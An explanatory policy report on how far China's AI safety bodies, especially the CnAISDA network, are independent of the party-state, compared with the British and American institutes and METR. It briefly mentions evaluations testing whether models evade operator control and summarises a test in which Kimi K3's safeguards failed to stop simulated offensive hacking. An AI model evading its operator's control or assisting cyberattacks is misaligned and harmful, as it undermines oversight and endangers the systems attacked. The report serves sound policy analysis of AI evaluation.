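# How independent China's AI safety research bodies are from the government

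## China's AI safety bodies and the party-state

China has no single government institute that tests whether advanced AI systems are safe. Universities, state-backed laboratories and research units inside ministries share the work. In February 2025 eight of them appeared together as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network meant to be China's counterpart to other governments' AI safety institutes. When one of these bodies reports that a model is safe or dangerous, the report may reflect the judgement of the researchers who ran the tests. It may also reflect the judgement of officials who chose what to test for or allowed the result to be published.

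Foreign governments have a practical interest in how independent these bodies are. After their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Sheehan (2026) warns that if Chinese officials say they are testing for some risk, the Americans cannot simply take their word for it. A research institute's report would be better evidence than an official's assurance only to the extent that the institute is independent of the government.

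### How the party-state is built

The term "party-state" covers the Chinese Communist Party and the government together, with Party bodies directing state ones. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, the Party leaves administration to the government but still leads it. The two have parallel hierarchies from Beijing down to small towns, and at every level the Party leader outranks the government leader. A provincial Party secretary, for example, outranks the governor. The seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee make the main decisions and also hold the leading posts elsewhere in the system. One of them is the Premier, who heads the State Council, China's cabinet.

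The Party directs the ministries partly from above, through commissions that bring senior officials together around a field such as cyberspace or science. These commissions have offices within the Central Committee's bureaucracy, and Lawrence (2024) notes in *China Primer* that Xi Jinping raised some of them from the lower rank of "leading small groups". The Party also keeps committees or groups of leading members inside state institutions and requires those institutions to report to higher Party bodies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System in Charts*. The Party's Organization Department, its personnel agency, assigns people to posts across the whole structure.

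Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, maps this structure for AI policy and concludes that real political power lies with the Party, whether through direct reporting lines or internal Party committees. Yet almost all of China's AI regulations have come from the ministries and main regulators, which sit at the level below the commissions. The bodies above them give direction and approval but seldom deal with the detail. A research institute therefore probably receives the Party's direction mostly indirectly, through the agency that supervises it and its own Party committee. Outsiders see little of this process, and Sheehan describes parts of the map as informed speculation.

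### The agencies that govern AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, is the office of a Party commission rather than a ministry. Xi used to chair that body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, chairs it now. *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, traces the CAC's origins. In 2011 the State Council created an internet information office within the propaganda system. In 2014 that office merged with the staff of a new Party group on cybersecurity, and in 2018 the State Council made clear that the result was "a single institution with two nameplates", listed among the bodies directly under the Central Committee.

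This status makes the CAC's work harder to check. As of 2022 it did not publish its budget, its internal structure, or the annual disclosure report that China's open-government rules require of state agencies, and DigiChina could find no lawsuit against it at the central level. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) puts the CAC directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, which does not fit the 2018 notice. The two bodies are linked through Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's director since 2018, who is also a deputy head of the department, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

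The CAC runs the system under which companies must register AI models and have them tested before release. For most of its time as an AI regulator, it concentrated on content security, the official aim of keeping politically prohibited or harmful material out of AI output. According to Sheehan, over roughly the past two years the CAC and the bodies under it, including the standards committee TC260, have widened their focus to include psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of human control.

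The other agencies that matter most here are departments of the State Council, as the NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) shows. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planning agency. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leadership apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, though nobody announced the role and how it works remains unclear. Part of the role became visible on 3 November 2026, when the NDRC held a press conference at which the government promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the next day that China still had no national statute devoted to AI.

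The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industrial uses of AI and related technical standards. It co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, largely through subordinate organisations that test, evaluate and certify products. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the best known of these.

The Ministry of Science and Technology funds major research projects and advises the leadership on scientific trends. It led China's early AI plans but has had a smaller role in domestic regulation since 2023, when it began hosting the office of the Party's science and technology commission. This arrangement, which resembles the CAC's, has drawn the ministry closer to the Party. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts AI diplomacy and coordinates AI issues through its arms control department. It has little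 technical capacity, and Asia Society observes that it depends heavily on outside experts, including an institute at Tsinghua University.

The regulation of generative AI illustrates how these agencies work together. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approved its interim measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*) at a meeting in May 2023. Six other agencies agreed to them, including the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry, and the measures took effect that August. The CAC's director signed first and the head of the NDRC second. The measures apply to anyone offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They exempt research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so a laboratory can study an unreleased model without being subject to these particular rules.

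None of these agencies both specialises in frontier AI risk (severe harm from the most advanced systems through misuse or loss of human control) and has authority over all the fields that this risk affects. Asia Society finds a similar gap between expertise and authority in Washington. The Chinese state has been expanding its own capacity to test models. In July 2026 the authorities began to build a safety benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, according to Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Still, research institutes hold much of the expertise needed to evaluate a model. The CAC is most likely the body with the power to keep a model off the market, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey of government-linked safety institutions.

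### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that studies, tests or coordinates work on risks from advanced AI. Observers disagree about which bodies qualify, such as the European Union's AI Office. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* takes the British and American institutes as its model and describes their three functions as technical research, standard-setting, and cooperation at home and abroad. The research centres on safety evaluations, which test whether a system has dangerous capabilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading its operator's control, and whether it is inclined to use them.

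Britain and the United States launched the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Both were new government agencies, whereas CnAISDA is a coalition of institutions that already existed, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. The American institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department. It cannot license or block models, and it examines companies' systems under voluntary agreements.

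A government institute is exposed to its government's politics in any country. The White House pushed out CAISI's newly appointed head in April 2026, four days into the job. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its model evaluations while the administration put a new executive order into effect. Asia Society describes both episodes. The first institutes are therefore not models of independence against which to measure the Chinese bodies. It is more useful to compare how easily findings can be attributed to the state. CAISI's published evaluations come, formally at least, from the US government, while readers of a finding by a Chinese university or laboratory have to work out how much state backing it has.

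### One word for safety and security

A further difficulty is that Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. The word appears in the ordinary terms for national security and cybersecurity, and in the term that English speakers translate as "AI safety". Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, points out that this often blurs the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad with much broader concerns, from model cybersecurity to politically sensitive content. When the context doesn't settle the meaning, Sheehan translates the word as "safety/security".

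The title of one draft national standard contains *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, twice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety" in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. CSET notes that the standard is mainly about stopping AI systems from generating content the Party finds objectionable, including pornography, hate speech and criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. Official events also mix the two senses. The government issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of China Cybersecurity Week in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

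The surrounding text sometimes shows whether *anquan* means safety or security. For years Chinese leaders spoke of making AI "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan thinks this phrase referred mainly to national security and China's own control over the technology. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The neighbouring clauses in that document cover disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while AI-generated content is covered in a separate section. Sheehan infers that the leadership meant large-scale threats to the public, though which threats remained unclear.

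The same ambiguity affects test results. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory, runs an evaluation platform called FlagEval with a category for "safety and values". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that this category covers help with cyberattacks and the disclosure of private information, as well as content "harmful to the national image". A model's overall score could therefore reflect political caution as much as protection against severe harm, and a model that scores badly is not necessarily dangerous by a foreign safety institute's standards.

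### Four kinds of body

The Chinese organisations that study AI safety fall into four broad kinds. Ministry research units, such as CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under MIIT, are part of the government. University institutes, such as Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, are part of institutions where the Party has extensive control over administration, staffing and research priorities. State-backed laboratories, such as BAAI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab), are standalone but depend wholly or mainly on public money. Organisations outside the state, such as Concordia AI, which connects Chinese safety researchers with foreign ones, may still work closely with state-backed partners. In July 2025, Concordia and the Shanghai AI Lab jointly published a framework for managing frontier AI risk.

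Some bodies are hard to classify. Asia Society places the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy, whereas *Chinese AISI Counterparts* treats the new safety bodies in Beijing and Shanghai as efforts of the two city governments. CnAISDA combines ministry units, universities and state-backed laboratories. DigiChina notes that all its members are subject to state supervision, but that supervision may not work the same way for each. A ministry can presumably instruct its own research unit directly, while it probably controls a Tsinghua professor through funding, appointments and the university's Party committee.

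## What it means for a research body to be independent of government

A government can control a research body in several ways, and it may use some of them and not others. One ministry might pay for an institute and never read its reports. Another might contribute nothing and still be able to stop a report from coming out. Asking whether a body is independent therefore means asking six questions, and the answers can differ:

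1. Who owns the body in law? A unit inside a ministry has no separate legal existence, so its superiors can reorganise or close it by order. A university or foundation can usually sign contracts and publish in its own name.
2. Who pays? A body with several funders, or with money promised for years ahead, can better afford to annoy one of them.
3. Who appoints and dismisses the head? A head with a fixed term, whom nobody can remove without stating a cause, risks less by releasing bad news.
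4. Who chooses the topics? Outsiders find this kind of control hard to detect, because a test that nobody ran leaves no trace.
5. Who can stop publication? This includes the power to delay a report, edit it or classify it.
6. Who grants access to the models? A developer has to agree before anyone can examine an unreleased or closed model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and test it without permission.

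Laws, budgets and appointment notices often establish who owns a research body, who pays for it and who picks its head. Research topics, publication and access depend more on habit and private agreement. These three also have the most direct effect on whether a particular finding reaches the public.

### Formal and actual independence

Political scientists faced a similar problem when they studied regulators. From the 1980s onwards, many European governments handed the regulation of telecoms, energy and financial markets to agencies outside the ministries. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies*, argued that politicians gave up this power largely to gain credibility. For example, a government that owns part of the national telephone company has a reason to favour it, so investors will doubt a promise of fair treatment that ministers can later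 break. They have more reason to believe the promise if the decision belongs to an agency that ministers cannot easily overrule.

Gilardi measured formal independence, meaning the freedom from government control that a body's rules on legal status, funding and appointments give it. He scored each agency from 0 to 1 on legal provisions covering the terms of its head and board, its obligations to government and parliament, its control over its money and staff, and its regulatory powers. An agency scores higher if, for instance, its head serves a long term and the government cannot dismiss its head over policy.

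Ministers may still interfere with an agency that scores high on formal independence. *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compared the formal independence of West European regulators with how they worked in practice, and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Other conditions mattered more, including the agency's age, the number of political actors who could block a change in the law, and its membership of European networks of regulators.

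Legal protection and independence in practice don't always go together. The head of a legally protected agency may still want another government job afterwards, or may take a minister's phone call as a hint. A minister may also leave an unprotected body alone because its good reputation is useful, or because nobody in the ministry has noticed what it is working on. That body is independent in practice, but the minister can quickly end its independence.

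The research on regulators applies only loosely to China's safety bodies. Regulators make binding decisions, while most safety institutes produce findings, so an institute's independence depends more on who controls its topics, publications and access than on its legal powers. The conditions Maggetti identified also look mostly unfavourable in China. CnAISDA dates only from 2025, and the Party has authority over every institution that might block a change in the rules. Rivalry between ministries may give a research institute some freedom, but a rival ministry offers much weaker protection than a parliament or court that can block government decisions.

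### Industry, expertise and legal authority

A research body can be independent of government and still depend on industry. If it needs a company's permission to test a model, the company has influence over it. A laboratory that both builds and evaluates models, as the Shanghai AI Lab does, has its own interest in the results. Government and industry interests can also overlap, since officials may suppress a finding to protect AI companies that the government wants to succeed.

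A body's expertise is also separate from its independence. The US Energy Department and its nuclear security agency have assessed Anthropic's models since April 2024 for the risk that they could help spread nuclear and radiological weapons. According to Asia Society, they do this work in a Top Secret environment. The evaluators may be the best qualified in the world, but they are government staff and contractors, and outsiders cannot read their results. A small private group with much less expertise could be far more independent.

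A body can have legal authority, meaning the power to make somebody act on its findings, without being independent. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has this power over models that companies offer to the public, and it is part of the party-state. A university institute in Beijing has no such power but may have somewhat more freedom. Authority can make independence harder to keep, because ministers and companies have more reason to seek control over a body that can block a product than over one that can only write about it.

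### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute scores poorly on most formal tests of independence. It is part of the government, which funds it. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) traces it to a taskforce that had operated since April 2023. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the government scrapped the science and technology department and moved AI policy and engagement with the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) describes the wider reorganisation as the prime minister's decision. Two months later, Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Jade Leung had become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser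 to the government's AI Taskforce. Leung therefore helps lead a body that assesses risks while also advising a taskforce that, in MLex's summary, aims to unlock opportunities for growth.

The institute has also lacked statutory powers. When a member of parliament asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to grant them, the minister, Feryal Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

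Yet in July 2026 the AI Security Institute published results on the hacking abilities of two open-weight models from Chinese companies, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and said it would test a third, Kimi K3, once the weights were public. It needed nobody's permission to do this, and the results embarrassed no British company. The British government has rarely had to face the hardest case, a damning report on a model it regards as a national asset. Britain's best-known developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. The institute's record is good evidence that it can publish, but weaker evidence of what would happen if a finding hurt the government that funds it.

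### The American centre in 2026

In April 2026, the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, after four days as head of CAISI, the American counterpart. Asia Society, citing the Washington Post's 24 April report of his removal, attributes the decision to his past at Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Department of War and with David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (The Daily Signal, 2026) reports that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction. On either account, the government could replace the head within days.

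In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. News of the June pause in publication came from a 9 June Wall Street Journal report that cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

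One possible explanation for the pause is the executive order signed a week earlier, which officials were then putting into effect. It set up voluntary government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs AI Cybersecurity Order After Debate Over Its Reach* (2026). It also told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, described these provisions in a letter asking the White House to let CAISI's research appear "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, because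 a published threshold for dangerous hacking ability could reveal what the government knows about attack and defence, but the same rule would also hide a report that was merely embarrassing.

Fall resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting head, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026).

The pause was partial. On 23 July CAISI (2026) and the British institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one test the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The assessment names Kimi K3 and another Chinese model but refers to the American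 models only as a group.

After the reported order to pause, CAISI could still publish a critical report on a foreign competitor. That may reflect the British partner's involvement, or the urgency of a model whose weights were about to become public. It would also be consistent with the government allowing findings about foreign products more readily than findings about American ones. But CAISI had earlier published findings about an American model. In November 2024, under its previous name, it and the British institute released a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

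Even CAISI's findings about Chinese models were reportedly restricted. In August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI no longer published what it found on censorship and propaganda in these models. Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study this subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

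By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The report put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Some critics feared that officials would alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the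 president might bring the centre more prominence and money.

CAISI's formal position changed little during these months. It had always been part of the Commerce Department, and the administration could always replace its head. But the administration began to use that power more, and CAISI became less independent in practice. Its earlier publications had shown that officials were willing to let it speak, but did not prove that they lacked the power to stop it. A good publication record is similarly limited evidence that a Chinese institute is independent.

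Americans still learned of the pause from journalists within days or weeks, and members of both parties wrote to the government about CAISI's publications. This scrutiny did not restore the reports, but it made readers aware that they were missing. If a Chinese ministry gave its research unit a similar instruction, foreign readers would be less likely to hear of it.

### A non-profit evaluator

METR, a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own and whether this could make them dangerous. No government owns it or appoints its head, and it chooses its own research topics. It relies on donations and does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it computing credits and free access to models.

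METR is least independent in its access to models. It has no legal right to see an unreleased model, so it can examine one only on terms that the developer accepts. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. METR is almost completely independent of government, but for that report it gave a company the power to stop publication. Because METR disclosed the arrangement, readers could take it into account.

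CAISI also depends on the developers' consent, because its agreements with them are voluntary. Limited access can weaken a test even when nobody interferes with the result. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 before releasing its weights, CAISI and its British partner could run only some of their cyber tests, and their estimate of the model's overall ability rested on a single benchmark. By contrast, they could switch off the safeguards on the closed American models and measure what the models could do without them.

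### A hypothetical case

Suppose a Chinese city government funds a safety institute, and the same city is home to a company that the state treats as a national champion. The institute tests the company's newest model and finds that a simple trick makes the model help an attacker break into a power station's control systems.

The case is invented, but DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, is a company of this kind. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as partly state-owned and attributes its valuation to its standing as a national champion and the expectation that the state will support it.

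Ownership mainly affects where a research institute's findings go. If the institute is part of a ministry or city department, its report is an internal government document that a superior would normally read first. Researchers at a legally separate institute can at least submit a paper under the institute's name, though they may choose not to. Chinese institutes can take several legal forms, which differ in how much protection they give.

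A safety institute funded by a city government has reason to be cautious about criticising the city's leading AI company. According to Graylin and colleagues, China's regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability, and both central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups. The city could lose on every one of those measures if the company's model gained a reputation for being dangerous. Nobody would need to threaten the institute's staff, who know that their next budget depends on the city. They would probably be bolder if half their money came from elsewhere.

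If a city government can dismiss a research institute's director at will, the director will probably ask an official before doing anything public. A director with a secure term could publish without asking and explain the decision afterward. An international reputation might also give a director some protection, because a well-known scientist is awkward to dismiss even when the rules allow it.

Control over topics determines whether the institute finds the flaw. Contacts close to China's regulators told Graylin that "safety" there means, in practice, security and control of information. An institute with these priorities would soon notice a model that criticised the Party, and might well test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, since these count as a security problem. It would be less likely to discover that a model tries to escape its operator's control, because Graylin found that this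 risk was still largely absent from Chinese developers' priorities. Some safety institutions, however, were paying it more attention.

If officials can stop publication, the institute will most likely report a flaw in a company's model privately to the regulator, and the company will quietly fix it. That could be good for safety. Security researchers everywhere commonly tell a developer about a flaw before they tell the public, so that attackers cannot exploit it in the meantime. A few weeks' silence would therefore reveal little about the institute's independence. Continued silence after the fix, or a paper that left out the company's name, would reveal more. However, foreign readers would not know that there had been a flaw, so the institute's record would look the same to them as if the model had been safe.

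Access to the model could change this outcome more than anything in the institute's charter. If the company keeps its model private, it can refuse to let the institute test the next one, and no outsider can check the result. If the weights are public, a laboratory in London or Washington may find the same flaw within days, as the joint tests of Kimi K3 suggest. Officials then gain little by withholding the Chinese report, and the institute looks incompetent or captured if it stays silent. The pressure to publish would weaken if Beijing restricted access to its best models. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, although company leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing weights.

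## The national AI safety association and its relation to the government

CnAISDA's founders say the government supports it, but the main accounts of the association cite no decree, charter or budget that would show which agency it answers to. This is partly because several institutes and parts of the bureaucracy wanted control of China's safety institute, and officials ended up with a network, which spared them from choosing among them.

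### From San Francisco to Paris

China attended the summits that led to the first safety institutes but did not join the network those institutes formed. A vice minister of science and technology led its delegation to Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China signed the summit's declaration. Chinese representatives also attended the follow-up meeting in Seoul in May 2024, but China did not join the governments that committed there to building a network of institutes. DigiChina lists the network's ten initial members as Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The US Commerce Department hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and some Chinese experts joined parts of it as individuals.

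By then prominent Chinese scientists had been asking for an institute for months. According to Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, publicly called for China to set one up and join the growing network at a conference in July 2024. Sheehan writes that people working on international AI policy also told the Chinese side it would need its own institute even to be considered for an invitation to San Francisco. Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pushing the government to form one.

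The lack of an institute was probably not the only obstacle, since the organisers invited Kenya and Australia, and neither had one in November 2024. Elmgren and Guest, writing that week, suggested that setting one up could embarrass a government that wants to lead on AI governance. Beijing would have been copying a Western model to join a Western-led network, and Washington might still have kept it out. Some Chinese participants thought the exclusion was deliberate. According to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, written by someone who attended its side events, the Chinese delegation saw the international network as a Western project to standardise model testing without China.

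Competition inside China also caused delay. Shanghai launched a safety body in July 2024, and Beijing followed in September with Beijing-AISI, whose English abbreviation copies the usual one for a national institute. Beijing-AISI hosted Britain's institute for a meeting that October. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a period of rumours in which several groups seemed to be bidding for the national role and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly analogous to a safety institute. Sheehan heard that ministries and other agencies also competed through the late summer and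 autumn over which of them would own the new body.

CnAISDA held its first event in Paris on 11 February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit. Days earlier, the official list of side events had already described it as the Chinese equivalent of an AI safety institute. Two of its members organised the event, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Tsinghua University, the latter through its Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Tsinghua I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports more than 60 experts and an online audience of over 140,000. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who chaired the meeting, linked the association to China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. He said the association would represent the Chinese side in dealings with safety institutes around the world.

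The association also circulated a document with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint in English and Chinese. Under the proposals, the United Nations would be central to consultations on AI governance, and safety institutes would lead dialogue on common risks and share good practice. Governments and scientists would also agree on red lines. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Both versions go well beyond content security. Singer and colleagues note that France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control.

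### The order of the words

The association's Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which matches the wording on Zeng's September 2024 slide. The English name reverses the order of "development" and "safety", drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association".

The Chinese name puts "development" first because Xi Jinping regularly speaks of balancing development and *anquan*, a word that covers both safety and security. A Chinese reader would therefore probably recognise a familiar official formula, and would not necessarily read the name as a promise to study catastrophic risk. Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may stress safety for foreign audiences while the Chinese order keeps development as the main concern at home. They also suggest a practical reason for choosing "association", which is that a second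 "network" would be easy to confuse with the international one.

The early English usage was too inconsistent to prove that there were two messages for two audiences, though the idea is plausible. I-AIIG's report on the launch puts development first in its headline and safety first in its closing paragraph. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became the association's main public advocate, put safety first but kept the word "Network" in a *South China Morning Post* article that month, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025). The organisers may simply not have settled on a translation before they went to Paris.

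### Eight members and no new agency

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) sorts the eight founding members into three groups:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **State-backed laboratories:** the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
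- **Government-affiliated think tanks:** CAICT and CCID, both under the industry ministry, MIIT.

The members of CnAISDA remain separate organisations with different legal statuses. Most were obvious choices because they already worked on AI safety or on advanced AI more broadly. CCID's inclusion surprised Singer and colleagues because it had played only a small part in international AI policy. CCID advises government, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and does work for the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might handle administration for CnAISDA, as it seems to do for industry bodies, or represent the interests of AI development alongside members more concerned with safety.

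Neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai safety body is a member of CnAISDA, although Zeng, who works at the Institute of Automation, is among the association's experts. No AI company is a member either. MIIT has two research units in the association, but the CAC, the country's main AI regulator, has none, so CnAISDA represents China abroad without it.

When someone in Paris asked why China had no safety institute, Fu gave the official reason for choosing a network. She said that many departments, institutions and companies in China already worked on AI safety, and that a network "rather than a research institute" would let everyone take part and share knowledge, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025). CISS is the Tsinghua security studies centre she leads.

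Singer and colleagues give a more political explanation for the same decision. A single institute would have forced the government to choose between organisations with overlapping claims, while a coalition raised the standing of several at once and let the leadership decide later who should do what. China also had examples in Canada, France and India, which had all spread the work over existing organisations. Geopolitechs interprets the loose structure more critically, as a sign that Chinese institutions had no unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not made up its mind, or preferred to leave things as they were.

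These explanations are more compatible than their tone suggests. A government that has not decided which institute to trust has good reason to praise a diverse ecosystem. Sheehan's account of agencies competing for ownership supports the political explanation. So does the omission of the two city bodies, which is hard to explain if the network was open to everyone. Still, the competition does not show that officials were indifferent to safety, since they could have wanted a serious institute but failed to agree on who should run it.

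The association's network structure also affects how the government could control it. An institute with one director and one budget gives a government an obvious way to apply pressure, as the White House did when it removed the head of the American centre. CnAISDA had announced no director whom the government could remove, but this also meant that nobody had the standing to publish an unwelcome finding in its name and defend it.

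### Staff, money and functions

In its first months, the association had little more than a name, a website and a list of people. DigiChina found that the site existed only in English and contained many broken links. The site named ten experts without giving their roles and listed Tsinghua as the main contact, with an address and telephone number at the university. Geopolitechs described the association as a network with no secretariat or executive body.

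In a June 2025 paper, Singer and colleagues reported that they could find no separate staff, research teams or budget for the association. They contrast this with the British institute, which began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In October 2025 the same three authors wrote in AI Frontiers that the association still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. This article updates their earlier finding but does not independently confirm it. Members may also lend the association people and money without announcing it. Even so, the lack of a Chinese-language website suggests that the association does not expect to deal with Chinese companies or officials in its own name.

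Singer and colleagues conclude that the association existed mainly to represent China in conversations with foreign institutes and to advise the government. It did not test models, though CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Lab did so separately. Many observers had expected a different kind of body after the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety in July 2024. In AI Frontiers, Singer and colleagues describe the result as more of an engagement platform than a supervision system.

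CnAISDA's record in 2025 is therefore little help in judging its independence, because it produced no findings that officials might have wanted to stop. Findings that foreign commentators credit to "China's AI safety institute" will usually be the work of one CnAISDA member, which has its own supervisors and reasons for publishing.

### What it has done since the launch

The association's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety, which it organised in July 2025 at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai with strong political backing. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls the plenary the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. Shanghai's executive vice mayor opened the session. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, which advises ministries and tests models, warned that advanced AI could help people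 misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

The session's most concrete result was a revised set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese AI companies. An industry alliance close to CAICT had issued the first version in December 2024 with 17 signatories. The new version broadened the sixth commitment, on frontier safety research, to include preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk settings, but it did not define those risks. It also added a seventh commitment, on taking part in international dialogue. Concordia AI reports that five companies joined the original 17, whereas the AI Frontiers article says DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The two accounts may differ over whether the earlier signatures carried over to the new text. CAICT had been running the project since before CnAISDA existed, and CnAISDA provided the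 venue for presenting the new version.

The association was much less visible at the next international summit, in India in February 2026. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, contrasts China's smaller delegation and fewer announcements with the prominent launch in Paris. A vice minister of science and technology spoke for China. I-AIIG, which had helped organise the Paris event, sent a researcher to India as an expert with the delegation. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026), a university news page, does not mention CnAISDA. This one omission proves little, but it suggests that Chinese experts can take part in these meetings without using the association's name.

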